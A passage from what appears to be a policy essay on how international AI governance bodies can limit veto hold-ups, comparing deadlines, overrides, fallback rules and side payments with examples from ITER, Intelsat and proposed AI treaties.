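Designers can keep vetoes and try to limit the damage. The table lists the main remedies, along with an example of each.

| Remedy | Example | What it helps with | New weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetoes on a short list of decisions | Forethought's AGI project | Hold-up and delay in routine work | The list may omit a dangerous decision, such as approving a training run |
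| Deadlines | Intelsat; the earlier version of MIRI's treaty | Endless talks | The stronger side can simply wait |
| Temporary emergency powers | The 30-day orders in MIRI's treaty | Sudden dangers | The old deadlock can return when the order lapses |
| Fallback rules | Aarne and Petrie's baseline for chips | Threats to shut everything down | Members who like the fallback have no reason to agree |
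| Overrides | The stockholder "failsafe" over Anthropic's trustees | A single stubborn veto holder | The people whom the veto restrains may control the override |
| Payments to objectors | Aarne and Petrie's concessions to a reluctant leader | Hold-up | More members may object |
| Shares in place of vetoes | Bostrom's Open Global Investment | Disputes over benefits | Owners may have little control |

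A short list of decisions subject to veto tends to grow. At ITER, an international fusion energy project, the decisions that require unanimity include the budget, the choice of director-general, the admission of new members and changes to how members share costs. On each of these, any member can withhold consent to extract concessions.

Intelsat's early voting rules show how a deadline can turn a veto into a delay. Important decisions needed the American votes plus another 12.5 percent, which required some European support. After 60 days the extra requirement fell to 8.5 percent, which the United States could get from non-European members. The Europeans could use the 60 days to argue against a decision, but they could not block it if the United States was willing to wait.

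For AI, a deadline should probably favour caution. If members have not answered within 60 days, a proposed safety rule could take effect while a proposed training run stayed banned. Countries worried about lost benefits would have reason to oppose this. Emergency powers are similarly easier to justify for tightening a limit than for loosening one.

Fallback rules change how much a holdout can demand. In the earlier example, every member got nothing if talks failed, so the ninth member could ask for nearly all of the 90. If the fallback is worth 6 to each member, the other eight will insist on at least 48 in total, and the ninth can get at most 42. But if the fallback is to keep the old rules, and those are worth 15 to the leading party, it will refuse an equal share of 10, however reasonable everyone else is.

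An override can help even if its threshold is very high. Suppose nine members vote independently and each is 80 percent likely to vote yes. A proposal has a 13 percent chance of passing if the vote must be unanimous, and a 44 percent chance if any eight members can overrule the ninth. No member can then hold up a decision alone, though two allies can still block it by voting together.

Payments work best when the objector has suffered a real loss that others can measure. Otherwise each payment encourages the next member to object. One way to discourage this is to offer a remedy for the stated objection instead of cash. For example, a government that says it fears a model is unsafe could receive its own inspectors, more tests and a later launch date. A sincere objector should want at least some of these, while one that only wanted money will probably ask for money again.
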